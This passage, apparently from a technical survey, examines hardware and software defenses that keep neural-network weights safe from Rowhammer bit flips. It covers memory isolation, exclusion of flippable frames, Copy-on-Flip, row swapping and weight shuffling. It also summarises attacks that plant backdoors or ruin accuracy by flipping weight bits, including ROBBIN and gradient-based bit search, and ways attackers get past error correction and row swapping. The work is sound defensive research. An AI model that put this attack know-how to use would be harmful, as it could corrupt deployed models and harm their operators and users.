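| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 subarray groups of 512 MiB | 16,384 MiB | 0 | 0% |
| Citadel, one zone | 16,400 MiB | 16 MiB | 0.1% |
| Citadel, zones of 16 chunks | 16,528 MiB | 144 MiB | 0.9% |
| Citadel, zones of 4 chunks | 16,928 MiB | 544 MiB | 3.3% |
| Citadel, every chunk separate | 18,736 MiB | 2,352 MiB | 14.4% |
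| Citadel with mirroring and inversion, every chunk separate | 21,856 MiB | 5,472 MiB | 33.4% |

A server that loads its model soon after boot will probably get large zones, since most chunks are still free. Loading the same model after weeks of other work could incur considerably more overhead.

The model's page tables add a little memory use. With 4 KiB pages, 16 GiB of weights needs 8,192 pages of tables (32 MiB), which would take about 102 MiB of memory if placed in zonelets. With 2 MiB pages, the model would need only about 16 pages of tables, so large pages are worth using here even though Citadel doesn't require them.

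Both designs therefore have acceptable overhead for one large model. Subarray groups are simpler and have a better worst case, while Citadel makes more sense if the server also runs many small programs that must be isolated from each other.

### Where to draw the domain for an inference server

An allocator protects weights only from programs outside the weights' domain, so the operator has to decide what else to put in that domain. The virtual machine is the most convenient boundary. Siloz places the guest's kernel, page cache and libraries in the same private groups as the weights, so another tenant can't flip bits in the cached model file or in the code that runs the model.

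Isolating each virtual machine does not protect the weights from outsiders' code running in the same virtual machine, such as scripts that customers upload or tools that a language model calls. Siloz may make hammering from inside the virtual machine easier, because it packs the machine's memory into fewer subarrays. Untrusted code should therefore run in its own virtual machine.

Citadel allows a narrower boundary. Its prototype treats each control group as a domain, which suits containers because each normally has its own control group. An operator could put the process that owns the weights in one control group and the processes that handle uploads or run tools in another. These processes would still have to exchange inputs and outputs. If they used a shared buffer in the weight domain's rows, an attacker who controlled one of the outside processes could hammer from that buffer, as CATTmew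 did from kernel buffers. Copying the inputs and outputs between domains avoids this, and they are small compared with the weights.

The narrowest option is to give the weights a domain separate from the rest of their process. Saxena and colleagues describe how a program could request this for chosen data, but they left it out of their prototype because it requires changes to the kernel and the program. This separation would be most useful when a serving program has to load plug-ins that the operator doesn't fully trust.

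Shared weights complicate the choice. Suppose eight processes use one 14 GB model, as in the earlier example. If a single operator owns all eight, they can belong to one domain, and a finished version of Citadel could let them share the weights safely. If they belong to eight tenants, private copies take 112 GB. Saxena and colleagues outline a design that needs less memory, in which the kernel moves any page that two domains share into a zonelet. Since a chunk of 16 rows holds only five zonelets, the model would take up about 45 GB, which is more than three times the size of the weights but less than half the memory for eight copies.

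### ColumnDisturb and the subarray boundary

Siloz relies on the premise that hammering in one subarray can't flip bits in another. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) shows that this isn't strictly true. In the paper's tests, repeatedly opening a row flipped bits in all 3,072 rows of its own subarray and the two adjacent ones.

*CODA* (2026) describes the layout that makes this possible, in which neighboring subarrays share a row buffer and some of the column wires, or bitlines, run through both. The flips fit this explanation because the affected cells shared columns with the aggressor row, and the columns affected in one neighboring subarray didn't overlap with those in the other.

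Citadel is more exposed to ColumnDisturb than Siloz is. Its security argument depends on hammering not disturbing rows beyond the guard rows, but ColumnDisturb can disturb every row in the subarray, and Citadel routinely puts several domains in one subarray. With Siloz, only the subarrays at the edge of a tenant's memory are next to another tenant's.

How much this matters depends on whether enough charge can leak before the next refresh. *ColumnDisturb* reports flips after 63.6 milliseconds, just within DDR4's normal 64-millisecond refresh interval and much sooner than in the tests described earlier. An operator therefore can't rely on ordinary refresh to stop the effect in every chip. Loughlin and colleagues saw no flips outside the hammered group, but their tool searches for patterns that disturb nearby rows, and a pattern designed to disturb columns might cause flips there. Their test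 is evidence that Siloz's boundary stops ordinary Rowhammer, but it doesn't rule out ColumnDisturb flips across that boundary.

*ColumnKeeper* (2026) warns that disturbance gets worse as manufacturers shrink DRAM cells, so newer memory could weaken the boundary further. An attacker can also spread activations over many rows of a subarray, since they all disturb the same columns. *CODA* considers this case, which a defense that watches for one heavily used row could miss. Existing defenses that refresh victim rows cover only a few rows on each side of the activated row, up to four in industry designs, whereas ColumnDisturb affects thousands.

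Both 2026 papers propose ways to mitigate ColumnDisturb. *CODA* assumes that the flips reach only adjacent subarrays. If so, Siloz could be adapted by leaving a subarray group empty at each end of a tenant's memory. For the 16 GiB model, two empty groups of 512 MiB would take up 1 GiB, about 6% of the model's size. With 1.5 GiB groups, they would take up 3 GiB. A server full of tenants with one group each would lose about half its memory, even if neighboring tenants shared the empty groups, so this layout would make sense only for large models. Loughlin and colleagues did not test it.

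### Prototypes and current practice

CATT, Siloz and Citadel are research prototypes. Loughlin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that servers relied on error-correcting memory and Target Row Refresh, and that they knew of no deployment of the other proposed defenses. Two of these researchers worked at Microsoft, but the company does not say on its page for the Siloz paper that it uses Siloz.

Loughlin and colleagues released a modified Ubuntu kernel, version 5.15, and a modified QEMU. Their code supports only two-socket servers with Intel Skylake or Cascade Lake processors, and only one setting for how the memory controller closes rows. Other hardware may need new drivers to translate addresses. Citadel is a change of about 1,600 lines to the same kernel version, and it still lacked real isolation for page tables when Saxena and colleagues described it in the preprint.

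Moving to DDR5 doesn't remove the need for such allocators. *Phoenix* (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026) found that the built-in defenses of DDR5 chips have far fewer blind spots than those of DDR4, but attackers can still get past them. The protection from isolation doesn't depend on which hammering pattern the attacker finds or how few activations that pattern needs. But someone would have to work out the address mapping for each new platform, and the Siloz drivers were written for DDR4.

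Several large cloud providers already avoid sharing memory between tenants, fix each virtual machine's memory when it starts, and use 2 MiB pages. Siloz was designed for these conditions. The practices block deduplication attacks and make steering harder, but they don't stop two tenants from having neighboring rows.

An operator with a two-socket server can get a crude version of the same protection from standard Linux. Each socket has its own memory modules, and hammering one module can't disturb another. The operator can restrict the serving program to one socket's memory and all untrusted programs to the other's. This provides only two isolated domains and may leave much of the server's memory unused. The kernel can place some of its own data on either socket, including page tables that an untrusted program could use to hammer nearby rows, so the operator has to check where the kernel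 puts this data.

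## Keeping weights off memory that is known to flip

Vulnerability-aware allocation controls which frames the weights occupy, whereas isolation controls who can hammer the rows next to them. The operator hammers the machine's memory in advance, lists every frame in which a bit flips, and never uses those frames for weights. If the list is complete, this protects the weights even from an attacker in the same security domain who can access the neighboring rows.

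### Excluding frames at startup

*CAn't Touch This* presents B-CATT, the first working system for keeping data off memory that is known to flip, alongside the CATT allocator. Earlier researchers had dismissed the idea because they expected it to waste too much memory.

B-CATT is a 64-line extension of GRUB, the program that starts Linux on many computers. The administrator runs a hammering tool and saves the addresses of the frames with repeatable flips. At every startup, GRUB adds these addresses to the list of memory that the kernel must not use. The kernel already uses this list to avoid areas reserved for hardware, so it needs no changes.

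On three older machines with 8 GB of memory each, the tool found 133, 31 and 23 such frames, or at most 0.0063% of memory. A known kernel attack succeeded after an average of 11 to 53 tries without B-CATT and failed in thousands of tries with it. B-CATT didn't measurably change performance. The list is far longer on newer memory.

### ROBBIN and its countermeasure

ROBBIN, the attack by Roy and colleagues, starts from a map of the flippable cells in the target's memory. It uses all of a frame's flips together, including those that would be unwanted damage in an attack such as OneFlip. For each page of weights, it simulates the flips of up to 20 promising frames and selects the frame that most strengthens the backdoor while keeping ordinary accuracy acceptable.

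On ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time on all three DDR4 modules from the OneFlip comparison, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 83%. No attack hammered more than 130 frames. An attacker who plans for the collateral flips that made OneFlip conspicuous can therefore still backdoor a model.

A defender can use the same map to keep weights out of the vulnerable frames. Roy and colleagues evaluated this for ResNet-20 on the second module:

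| Weight format | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with exclusion | Backdoor success under attack | Backdoor success with exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | 85% | 91% | 90% | 49% |
| 8-bit integer | 86% | 91% | 95% | 62% |

The remaining 49% and 62% come from the trigger, an optimized 10-by-10-pixel patch that fools the undamaged model just as often. No memory defense can lower those figures. The experiment also assumes a complete list of vulnerable frames, so it shows what exclusion achieves when testing finds every such frame, but not whether real testing would find them all.

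### How much memory exclusion takes

Roy and colleagues found flips in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the frames they tested on the three modules. Even the lowest share is over 1,000 times that of B-CATT's worst machine. Newer chips flip more easily, and hammering tools have improved. The shares could be higher still, because the researchers chose a four-row hammering pattern to limit collateral damage, and patterns with 7 or 15 rows flipped more bits per page.

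If each cell is flippable with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected share of excluded frames is

$$1 - (1-p)^{32{,}768}$$

because a 4 KiB frame has 32,768 bits. The 40 Blacksmith modules mentioned earlier range from 0.11 to 2,065 flippable bits per million, with a median of 33, according to Abumandour and colleagues. The table combines the shares this formula predicts with the ones that Roy and colleagues measured. The last column shows how much memory the operator would have to search to find enough clean frames for 16 GiB of weights.

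| Memory | Frames excluded | Memory needed for 16 GiB of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least vulnerable of the 40 modules | 0.4% | 16.1 GiB |
| Roy and colleagues, first module | 7.1% | 17.2 GiB |
| Roy and colleagues, second module | 36.7% | 25.3 GiB |
| Roy and colleagues, third module | 60.9% | 40.9 GiB |
| Median of the 40 modules | 66% | 47.2 GiB |
| Most vulnerable of the 40 modules | nearly 100% | No clean frames |

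Real cells are not independent. Di Dio, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Copy-on-Flip*, counted the affected pages in the same Blacksmith data. Two modules had almost the same number of flips, 3,051 and 3,171, but these affected 4.1% of pages on one and only 1.6% on the other. When flippable cells cluster, several share a frame, so fewer frames contain any. The predicted 66% is therefore more likely too high than too low for a module of that density.

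B-CATT withholds the rejected frames from every program, whereas Roy and colleagues propose withholding them only from weights, so other data can still use them. This saves memory but leaves shared libraries, page tables, and other data on frames that flip, and an attacker can use those flips to damage a model indirectly.

Exclusion also works badly with huge pages. A 2 MiB page has about 16.8 million bits, so if cells were independent, only 16% of these pages would be clean even on the least vulnerable module, and practically none would be at the median density. The operator would have to use ordinary 4 KiB pages and give up the protection of a large reserved region.

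Recording the vulnerable frames is easy, since at one bit per frame the list for a 128 GB server takes up 4 MiB. Making Linux apply the list only to weights is harder. A loader with administrator rights could request more memory than it needs, look up which frames it received and keep only the clean ones. It would also have to pin the pages, which prevents the kernel from moving them, because Linux sometimes relocates data to create larger free blocks.

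### Excluding only some of the vulnerable frames

Roy and colleagues suggest saving memory by excluding only the frames with the most repeatable flips, since ROBBIN needs few frames. They do not establish how well this would work against an attacker who adapts.

Roy and colleagues' own results suggest that excluding the worst frames would not work very well. ROBBIN succeeded about 90% of the time even on the module with the fewest vulnerable frames, which also had the fewest flips per frame. Removing the worst frames from a bad module might only make it resemble that one, and the attacker could repeat the search among the remaining frames. CoarseHammer would be even harder to stop, because it can use any flip in its target parameters and needs few frames. The first module had 18,637 vulnerable frames in the one gigabyte that Roy and colleagues tested, so excluding the worst 90% would still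 leave more than 1,800.

It might work better to exclude frames according to which bits can flip. Abumandour and colleagues note that bit-search attacks almost always target the top bit of an 8-bit weight. At the median density, only about 13% of frames would have a flippable cell under a top bit, and 24% under either of the top two. If that 24% were excluded, a single flip could change a weight by at most a quarter as much as a top-bit flip would, and far more memory would remain usable than if 66% of frames were excluded.

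The small high-precision parameters would still need completely clean frames, but they occupy only 289 pages in Gemma-2-2B. An operator could expect to find that many clean frames among about 850, or 3.3 MiB of memory. These estimates come from the independent-cell formula, not from tests, and both layouts would fail wherever the map of flippable cells is wrong.

### Why a memory test can miss flippable cells

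*CAn't Touch This* argues that a test doesn't have to find every flippable cell, because attackers use the same tools and would miss the same cells. This holds only until someone finds a better hammering pattern. TRRespass, an older tool, flipped bits on 15 of the 40 modules, while Blacksmith did so on all 40. An operator who had tested with TRRespass would have found nothing to exclude on the other 25.

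The test result also depends on the data in memory. A cell that flips only from 1 to 0 will pass if it holds a 0, and Di Dio and colleagues note that flips are unlikely when the neighboring row holds the same values. Roy and colleagues therefore tested each victim row filled with zeros and then with ones. Real weights produce many other combinations, so these two patterns don't cover every case. Temperature also affects how easily cells flip, so a test on an idle server may miss some cells that flip at the server's normal operating temperature.

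Repeating the same test can give different results. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) reports 1,000 measurements of each row's Rowhammer threshold, and the threshold changed over time in every row tested. In one row, the threshold ranged from 1,740 to 2,040 activations, and in another from 3,242 to 11,498. A test that opened the aggressor row 5,000 times could pass the second row even though 3,242 activations are sometimes enough to flip a bit.

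The defender can reduce this problem by hammering as hard as the machine allows, since that exposes every cell except those whose threshold is close to the limit. Finding those cells takes many repeated tests. If a cell flips in 1% of tests, 100 tests still have a 37% chance of missing it, and bringing that chance below 1% takes about 460 tests.

Thorough testing is also slow. Roy and colleagues found that the number of flips in a row varied widely after 100 to 200 refresh cycles of hammering and settled by 500. At 64 milliseconds per cycle, 500 cycles take 32 seconds. An 8 GiB module has about a million rows of 8 KiB, so even if each run tested five rows at once, one pass would take about 78 days. Testing both zeros and ones would double that. The defender has to test all the memory that might hold weights, while an attacker can stop after finding a few useful frames.

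An ordinary test program can't reach memory that the kernel or other programs are using. *CAn't Touch This* suggests repeating the test across reboots, because different frames are free each time. Memory that the kernel always reserves still goes untested, but weights won't be stored there.

Finally, the list can go out of date. *CAn't Touch This* found no long-term data on whether aging makes more cells flippable, and recommended automatic retests if it does. The operator also needs a new list after replacing a module or changing any setting that alters how addresses map to rows.

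Exclusion therefore works better alongside other defenses than alone. Each excluded frame leaves the attacker one fewer to use, but vulnerable frames that the test missed can still hold weights, and an attacker who finds one can still try to steer a page onto it.

### Copy-on-Flip: retiring frames after a warning

Copy-on-Flip, the defense by Di Dio and colleagues, moves data and retires the memory frame after hardware reports a flip, rather than testing memory in advance. It requires error-correcting memory, which is common in servers.

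Like ZebRAM's code, this memory corrects one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two. Two flips usually crash the system, but three can go unnoticed. The correction alone stops attacks that flip one isolated bit, such as OneFlip. To get past it, attackers look for a word with three flippable bits, causing only one correctable error at a time, and then flip all three bits together. Copy-on-Flip uses the corrected errors from that search as a warning:

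1. When the controller reports the first corrected error in a frame, the kernel marks the frame.
2. At the second error, the kernel pauses all user programs so that the attacker can't keep hammering.
3. It copies the data to another frame and updates the page tables.
4. It marks the old frame as unusable and lets the programs continue.

The kernel retires a frame after two errors rather than three because an attacker who knows two of the flippable bits might guess the third. It counts errors per frame because controllers often report the frame but not the word. It may therefore retire a frame whose two errors were in different words and posed no immediate danger.

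Di Dio and colleagues changed about 600 lines of Linux 5.4.1, mostly to make more of the kernel's own memory movable. They compared it with the unmodified kernel:

| Workload | Performance cost |
| --- | --- |
| Standard processor benchmarks | 0.2% |
| Browser benchmark | 1.1% |
| Small operating system operations | 1.9% |
| Web server at full load | 10.56% |

The web server slowed down most because it constantly uses the kernel memory that Copy-on-Flip changes. A model running on the CPU spends most of its time on calculations in its own memory, so it would probably slow down by an amount closer to the CPU benchmarks. But those benchmarks ran with automatic huge pages turned off, and large models often benefit from huge pages.

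Moving the data takes little time. In a simulated attack that made the kernel retire a frame every 22 seconds, web server throughput fell by only another 0.69%.

One estimate from the Blacksmith data is that a sustained attack would retire a median of 1.26% of memory, and 9.3% on the worst modules. These figures are probably too low. The data covers a 256 MB buffer, but the most vulnerable module's 138,601 flips match the density of 2,065 per million bits only if Blacksmith hammered about 67 million bits, or 8 MB. The remaining pages seem safe partly because the test didn't hammer them. An attacker who hammered all the memory they could access could probably force the kernel to retire much more.

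Copy-on-Flip could move 95.32% of the pages on the test system. The other 4.68% were mostly kernel data that needs fixed physical addresses, along with buffers that devices access directly. The kernel can move weights in ordinary private memory or the page cache, but it can't move pinned memory. Programs often pin memory to speed up transfers to a graphics card, and hypervisors normally pin all the memory of a virtual machine that controls a device directly. Copy-on-Flip therefore may not protect weights on many servers with graphics cards.

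Di Dio and colleagues tested Copy-on-Flip with artificial errors because public Rowhammer tools caused no flips on their machine. They used a hardware feature to inject correctable errors into each type of memory that Copy-on-Flip covers, and Copy-on-Flip detected every error and moved the data. This confirms that the mechanism works, but not how often real hammering would flip three bits in one word before the kernel received two warnings. The researchers expect such blind hammering to cause a detectable error and a crash almost every time, which would interrupt the service but not leave a corrupted model running.

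On DDR5, the chip's internal error correction can delay the warning, because Copy-on-Flip sees only the errors that get through to the memory controller.

Linux also loses its list of retired frames when the server restarts. An operator can save the list and exclude those frames at the next startup, as B-CATT does. Over time, this would build a record of flippable frames without a full memory test, but the record would include only frames in which the controller has already reported errors.

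## Moving and refreshing the most flip-sensitive weight rows

A defender can also leave the weights in vulnerable memory and recharge or move the most sensitive rows while the model runs, before hammering flips a bit in them. Most designs of this kind need a new memory controller, so they can't protect existing servers. HammerDodger is the exception because it runs in software.

### Ranking weights with the attacker's own search

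Protecting more rows adds more overhead, so the defender has to decide which rows matter most. *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) identifies them by running a bit-search attack on a private copy of the model. The search uses a small batch of test images (128 by default) to calculate the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, with respect to each bit. The gradient estimates how much flipping that bit would change the loss.

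The gradient for each bit is its weight's gradient multiplied by the weight's scale and by the bit's place value, which is 1 for the lowest bit and −128 for the top bit. If the scale is 0.01 and the loss rises by 2 for each unit added to the weight, the lowest bit has a gradient of 0.02 and the top bit has a gradient of −2.56, so changing the top bit from 1 to 0 would raise the loss by about 2.56. The search therefore nearly always picks top bits.

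One round of the search works as follows:

1. In each layer, the search finds the bit with the largest gradient.
2. It compares the layers and flips the bit that raises the loss most.
3. It recalculates the gradients and repeats both steps until accuracy is close to random guessing.

The defender records the flipped bits, restores the model and runs another round in which the search skips those bits. Each round finds the bits an attacker would target if the earlier ones were protected. An undefended ResNet-20 collapsed after 20 flips, so finding 1,150 bits to protect would take at most about 58 rounds. It would probably take fewer, because the bits left for later rounds are less damaging and more flips are needed to collapse the model.

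DRAM recharges whole rows, so the defender's last step is to find which rows hold the chosen bits. For a small model, the ranking can be almost pointless because every row may hold some of them. An 8-bit ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which would fill only 33 rows of 8 KiB in a single bank. If 1,150 sensitive bits were spread evenly over those rows, each row would have about 35 of them, and the defender would have to protect the whole model.

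### DNN-Defender's four-step swap

DNN-Defender, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the Design Automation Conference in 2024, regularly swaps each sensitive row with another row in the same subarray. It uses RowClone, an earlier technique that copies a row without sending its data to the processor. The memory controller opens the source row, which loads its contents into the row buffer, and then opens the destination row without first closing the bank. The buffer then overwrites the destination row with the source row's data.

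The swap uses one reserved row as temporary storage:

1. The controller picks a random row in the subarray and copies it to the reserved row.
2. It copies the sensitive row to the random row's old location.
3. It copies the random row's data from the reserved row to the sensitive row's old location.
4. It copies one of the less important weight rows to the reserved row.

The fourth step recharges a row that the ranking left out, which gives the rest of the model some protection with little overhead. It also prepares the next swap. That row now has a copy in the reserved row, so it can serve as the next random row, and the controller can skip step 1. Each swap after the first therefore takes three copies instead of four.

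Copying a row refreshes it because reading a DRAM cell also recharges it. When the controller opens a row, the bank's amplifiers detect the small charge in each cell and restore the cell to a full 0 or 1. After the copy, an attacker who had already opened the neighboring row 4,000 times has to start again. Like an ordinary refresh, the copy can't repair a bit that has already flipped.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows where the sensitive row has moved and starts hammering its new neighbors. Against this attacker, the protection comes from recharging the row, not from moving it, and the controller could recharge it much faster by opening and closing it in place. Moving the row still helps if the attacker can't find its new location. It also avoids opening a row in the same place hundreds of times per refresh interval, since those repeated openings could supply the few nearby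 activations that Half-Double needs.

### How many rows fit in the time budget

The controller has to get to every sensitive row before an attacker can reach the Rowhammer threshold. Zhou and colleagues use a threshold of 4,800 activations and 90 nanoseconds per copy, or 270 nanoseconds per swap. Their paper doesn't give a value for the time per activation, but Saileshwar, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Row-Swap*, put it at about 45 nanoseconds for DDR4. The number of swaps that fit is then

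$$\frac{4{,}800 \times 45\ \text{ns}}{270\ \text{ns}} = 800$$

This limit applies to each bank because banks can work in parallel. The table gives the limit at lower thresholds and how much weight data it would cover in a 16-bank memory if weights filled the protected rows. The threshold of 1,740 is the lowest that *Variable Read Disturbance* reports for the two rows described earlier.

| Rowhammer threshold | Time to reach it | Swaps per bank | Weights covered |
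| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 | 216 µs | 800 | 100 MiB |
| 1,740 | 78 µs | 290 | 36 MiB |
| 1,000 | 45 µs | 166 | 21 MiB |
| 500 | 22.5 µs | 83 | 10 MiB |

At a threshold of 4,800, the controller could therefore protect all of an 8-bit ResNet-50, which takes up less than 25 MiB. An 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B takes up about 3 GiB, roughly 30 times what the controller can protect, so for language models it has to rank the rows and protect only the most flip-sensitive ones.

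Using the whole budget would also slow the memory down a lot. In the paper's timing formula, one cycle is the time it takes to reach the threshold plus the time for the swaps. A bank with 800 sensitive rows would spend half its time on swaps, or 216 microseconds of each 432-microsecond cycle. DNN-Defender doesn't count activations, so it would have to keep swapping even when nobody was attacking.

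Zhou and colleagues report a higher capacity, about 28,000 protected bits at a threshold of 4,000, assuming the worst case of one bit per row. On the 16-bank memory in their hardware comparison, that would be 1,750 rows per bank, but 45 nanoseconds per activation allows only 667. Their figure would require about 118 nanoseconds per activation, which gives the defender too much time if an attacker can activate rows at the full DDR4 rate.

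The paper's hardware comparison lists 0.02% of extra chip area and no extra memory. The memory figure looks too low, because each subarray needs a reserved row and the controller has to record where it has moved every row, or the model would read the wrong weights.

### What the simulations found

The target in the main test was an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Three of the other designs in the table also protect memory by moving rows. Randomized Row-Swap and Secure Row-Swap move the rows that the attacker opens, while SHADOW shuffles rows within a subarray. RA-BNN instead retrains the model with one-bit weights, which lowers its accuracy before any attack to 90.18%, compared with 91.71% for all the other models.

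| Defense | Attempted flips | Accuracy after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 10.90% |
| RA-BNN | 1,150 | 10.00% |
| Randomized Row-Swap | 342 | 75.65% |
| Secure Row-Swap | 378 | 75.92% |
| SHADOW | 985 | 88.80% |
| DNN-Defender | 1,150 | 91.71% |

The model protected by DNN-Defender lost no accuracy because the simulation assumed that the 1,150 protected bits couldn't flip. The result shows that the swaps would fit in the available time under the paper's assumptions, but not that they would stop real hammering.

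Zhou and colleagues tested the defense entirely in simulation, modeling the circuits in an old 45-nanometer manufacturing process and the rest of the computer in gem5, a widely used simulator. A real version would need both a memory controller that can issue RowClone's unusual pair of commands and software that tells the controller which rows are sensitive.

The more informative test gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense. The attacker ran the same search but skipped every protected bit and flipped the most damaging of the rest. On VGG-11, the attacker needed about six times as many additional flips to do the same damage when the number of protected bits rose from 2,000 to 8,000. With 24,000 protected bits, the attack did little better than random flips.

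Zhou and colleagues describe 24,000 bits as only about 4% of the model, but this can't be right. It would give VGG-11 a total of 600,000 bits, or 75,000 8-bit weights, which is less than a third of the much smaller ResNet-20. The convolutional layers of a standard VGG-11 have about 9.2 million weights, or 74 million bits. The protected share is therefore

$$\frac{24{,}000}{74{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

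The mistake overstates the defense's overhead, at least when it is measured in bits. Measured in rows, the defender would be protecting practically the whole model, because the 9.2 million weights would fill about 1,125 single-bank rows and 24,000 evenly spread bits would put about 21 in each. That is feasible for VGG-11, since it comes to about 70 rows per bank, and swapping them would take 8% of the bank's time at a threshold of 4,800.

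The layout of the weights matters more than the ranking here. If the operating system scattered the model's pages so widely that each of the 24,000 bits was in a different row, each bank would have 1,500 sensitive rows, almost twice the limit. DNN-Defender would therefore work much better with an allocator that keeps the weights together.

### DRAM-Locker: blocking the neighboring rows

*DRAM-Locker*, a 2024 design by the same group (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues), stops programs from opening the rows next to the weights. It keeps a list of locked rows in SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. The memory controller checks every read and write against this list and skips any request for a locked row, so an attacker's requests for those rows never reach the DRAM.

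The design locks the neighboring rows rather than the weights because the model reads its weights constantly and would have to keep unlocking them. If another program has data in a locked row, it needs special instructions to reach it. These swap the locked row with a free one, using three RowClone copies and a buffer row. The data is then available at the free row's location, while the location next to the weights stays locked. After 1,000 more reads and writes, the controller locks the data's new location too.

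DRAM-Locker avoids counting activations, but it adds a table lookup to every memory access and requires changes to programs or the compiler. It also assumes that hammering affects only adjacent rows. Stopping attacks from farther away would require locking more rows on each side. For one contiguous block of weights, empty guard rows take so little memory that keeping data in locked rows would save almost none. DRAM-Locker makes more sense for scattered weights, or for page tables, which it can protect in the same way.

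Zhou and colleagues also tested how reliably the copies work by simulating 10,000 swaps in worst-case cells and varying the components' electrical properties, as happens in manufacturing. Without variation, no swaps failed, but 0.14% failed with variation of up to 10%, and 9.6% with variation of up to 20%. Even a 0.14% failure rate would be far too high for ordinary memory. DNN-Defender uses the same kind of copy. If its swaps failed at that rate, they would damage about one row per cycle in a bank with 800 sensitive rows, and the defense would corrupt the model faster than many attackers could. Any hardware version would need much more reliable copying or a way to check each copy.

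### HammerDodger: shuffling the weights in software

*HammerDodger* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2023) moves weights without changing the hardware. This works because a network's channels can be in any order. A convolutional layer's output channels are the next layer's inputs. If the software swaps channels 1 and 4 in the first layer and makes the same swap in the next layer's inputs, the model gives the same answers, but the weights are in different places in memory.

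A layer with $n$ output channels has $n!$ possible channel orders. HammerDodger picks a new order at random for each layer and applies it to everything that depends on the channels, including the normalization parameters. Where a network adds the outputs of two layers, both must use the same order. The inputs of the first layer and the outputs of the last layer keep their original order so the program can still interpret them.

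Gongye and colleagues recommend shuffling about once a second. DeepHammer took dozens of seconds to steer and flip a target row, so a different weight would probably be there by the time the flip happened. The flip would then be effectively random, and a random flip usually does little harm to an 8-bit weight.

Some random flips land on important bits, so HammerDodger also monitors the model. It stores the correct raw outputs for 20 reference images. After each batch of normal work, it runs one of these images and measures how much the outputs differ from the stored ones. If the average difference over the 20 images exceeds a limit, it reloads the model from disk.

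| Model | Weights | Shuffle | Monitoring check | Reload | Throughput loss without reloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 2.4 ms | 0.4 ms | 26 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.47 million | 4.7 ms | 0.6 ms | 37 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.69 million | 14.4 ms | 1.6 ms | 210 ms | 1.4% |

These costs are low, and even under attack, frequent reloads reduced ResNet-18's throughput by less than 10%. Smaller models lose a larger share of their throughput because reloading takes long compared with their inference time. Gongye and colleagues tested protection by flipping chosen bits in software rather than by hammering memory, and averaged the results over 4,000 shuffles per model.

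Language models would be harder to protect. At the speed measured for ResNet-18, shuffling 3.2 billion weights would take about four seconds, so the software couldn't do it once a second. The monitor would also probably miss a backdoor that barely affects normal inputs, because the outputs for the reference images would barely change. Reloading can also fail. HammerDodger's loader maps the model file, so if an attacker has flipped a bit in the page cache, the reload will copy the error into the new model.

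Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) extend the same idea to code in *ObfusBFA*, which inserts random dummy operations into the model and its libraries to shift the positions of vulnerable bits. To check that random flips in code are mostly harmless, they reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a build of OpenBLAS, one at a time. Only 85 of these reversals reduced ResNet-50's accuracy, and another 148 caused a crash or a timeout. An attack such as FrameFlip, which depends on hitting one of the few damaging jumps, would therefore usually fail if the attacker no longer knew where those jumps were.

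### Randomized Row-Swap: moving the attacker's row

The memory controller can also monitor for hammering and move the row the attacker is opening. This protects all data in memory, so nobody has to rank the weights or give the controller their locations.

Saileshwar and colleagues designed Randomized Row-Swap for a Rowhammer threshold of 4,800 activations. The memory controller tracks the most frequently activated rows in each bank and swaps a row with a random one in the same bank each time its activation count reaches a multiple of 800. A table in SRAM records the new location of each swapped row. Swaps use the normal memory channel, so the design works with standard memory modules, but each swap blocks the channel for about 1.5 microseconds.

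The controller has to act at 800 activations because an attacker might find the same physical location again by luck. After each swap, the attacker picks another row at random and opens it 800 times. If six of these attempts hit the same physical location within one refresh interval, that location reaches 4,800 activations. With $N$ rows in a bank, $B$ attempts per interval and $k$ hits needed, the expected number of intervals before the attack succeeds is

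$$\frac{1}{N \binom{B}{k} \left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^k \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{B-k}}$$

For a bank with 131,072 rows, about 1,575 attempts per interval and six hits, this gives an expected time of 1.9 billion 64-millisecond intervals, or 3.8 years. The result is very sensitive to the swap point. Swapping at 960 activations, so that five hits are enough, would reduce the expected time to 6.9 days, while swapping at 685 would increase it to 762 years.

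In simulations of 78 workloads, Randomized Row-Swap slowed programs by 0.4% on average. It needed 686 KB of SRAM per memory rank, which used about 0.9 watts. None of the workloads was a neural network, but those with a large memory footprint caused fewer than five swaps per interval because they spread their accesses over many rows. A language model that reads gigabytes of weights would probably also cause few swaps.

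The estimate of 3.8 years was too optimistic. *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (Woo, Saileshwar and Nair, 2022) describes an attack pattern called Juggernaut that breaks Randomized Row-Swap in less than a day. It exploits the swaps themselves, since each swap also opens rows and so adds to the count of row openings. The paper proposes Secure Row-Swap as a replacement.

### AQUA: a quarantine region

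*AQUA*, by Saxena, Saileshwar and colleagues, moves heavily activated rows to a reserved quarantine region where they can't do harm, rather than relying on luck. Only the memory controller can access this region. At a Rowhammer threshold of 1,000 activations, the controller moves a row there after 500 activations, then to another place in the region after every 500 more. The limit is half the threshold because the controller regularly resets its counters, and an attacker could activate a row almost 500 times before a reset and almost 500 times after it.

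The region has to be large enough that the controller never reuses a location within one refresh interval. With 16 banks, an attacker can trigger 16 moves in the time it takes to open a row 500 times (22.5 microseconds) plus the time for the moves themselves (1.37 microseconds each). The number of locations needed is

$$\frac{64\ \text{ms} \times 16}{22.5\ \mu\text{s} + 16 \times 1.37\ \mu\text{s}} \approx 23{,}053$$

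or 180 MB in a 16 GB memory. No physical row reaches 1,000 activations, so the protection doesn't depend on hiding where the rows go. It also stops Half-Double, which needs far more activations of a single row.

The table compares the two designs at a threshold of 1,000, using the AQUA paper's figures. The SRAM figures are per rank and exclude the activation counters, which both designs need.

| | Randomized Row-Swap | AQUA |
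| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations before a row moves | 166 | 500 |
| Average slowdown | 19.8% | 2.1% |
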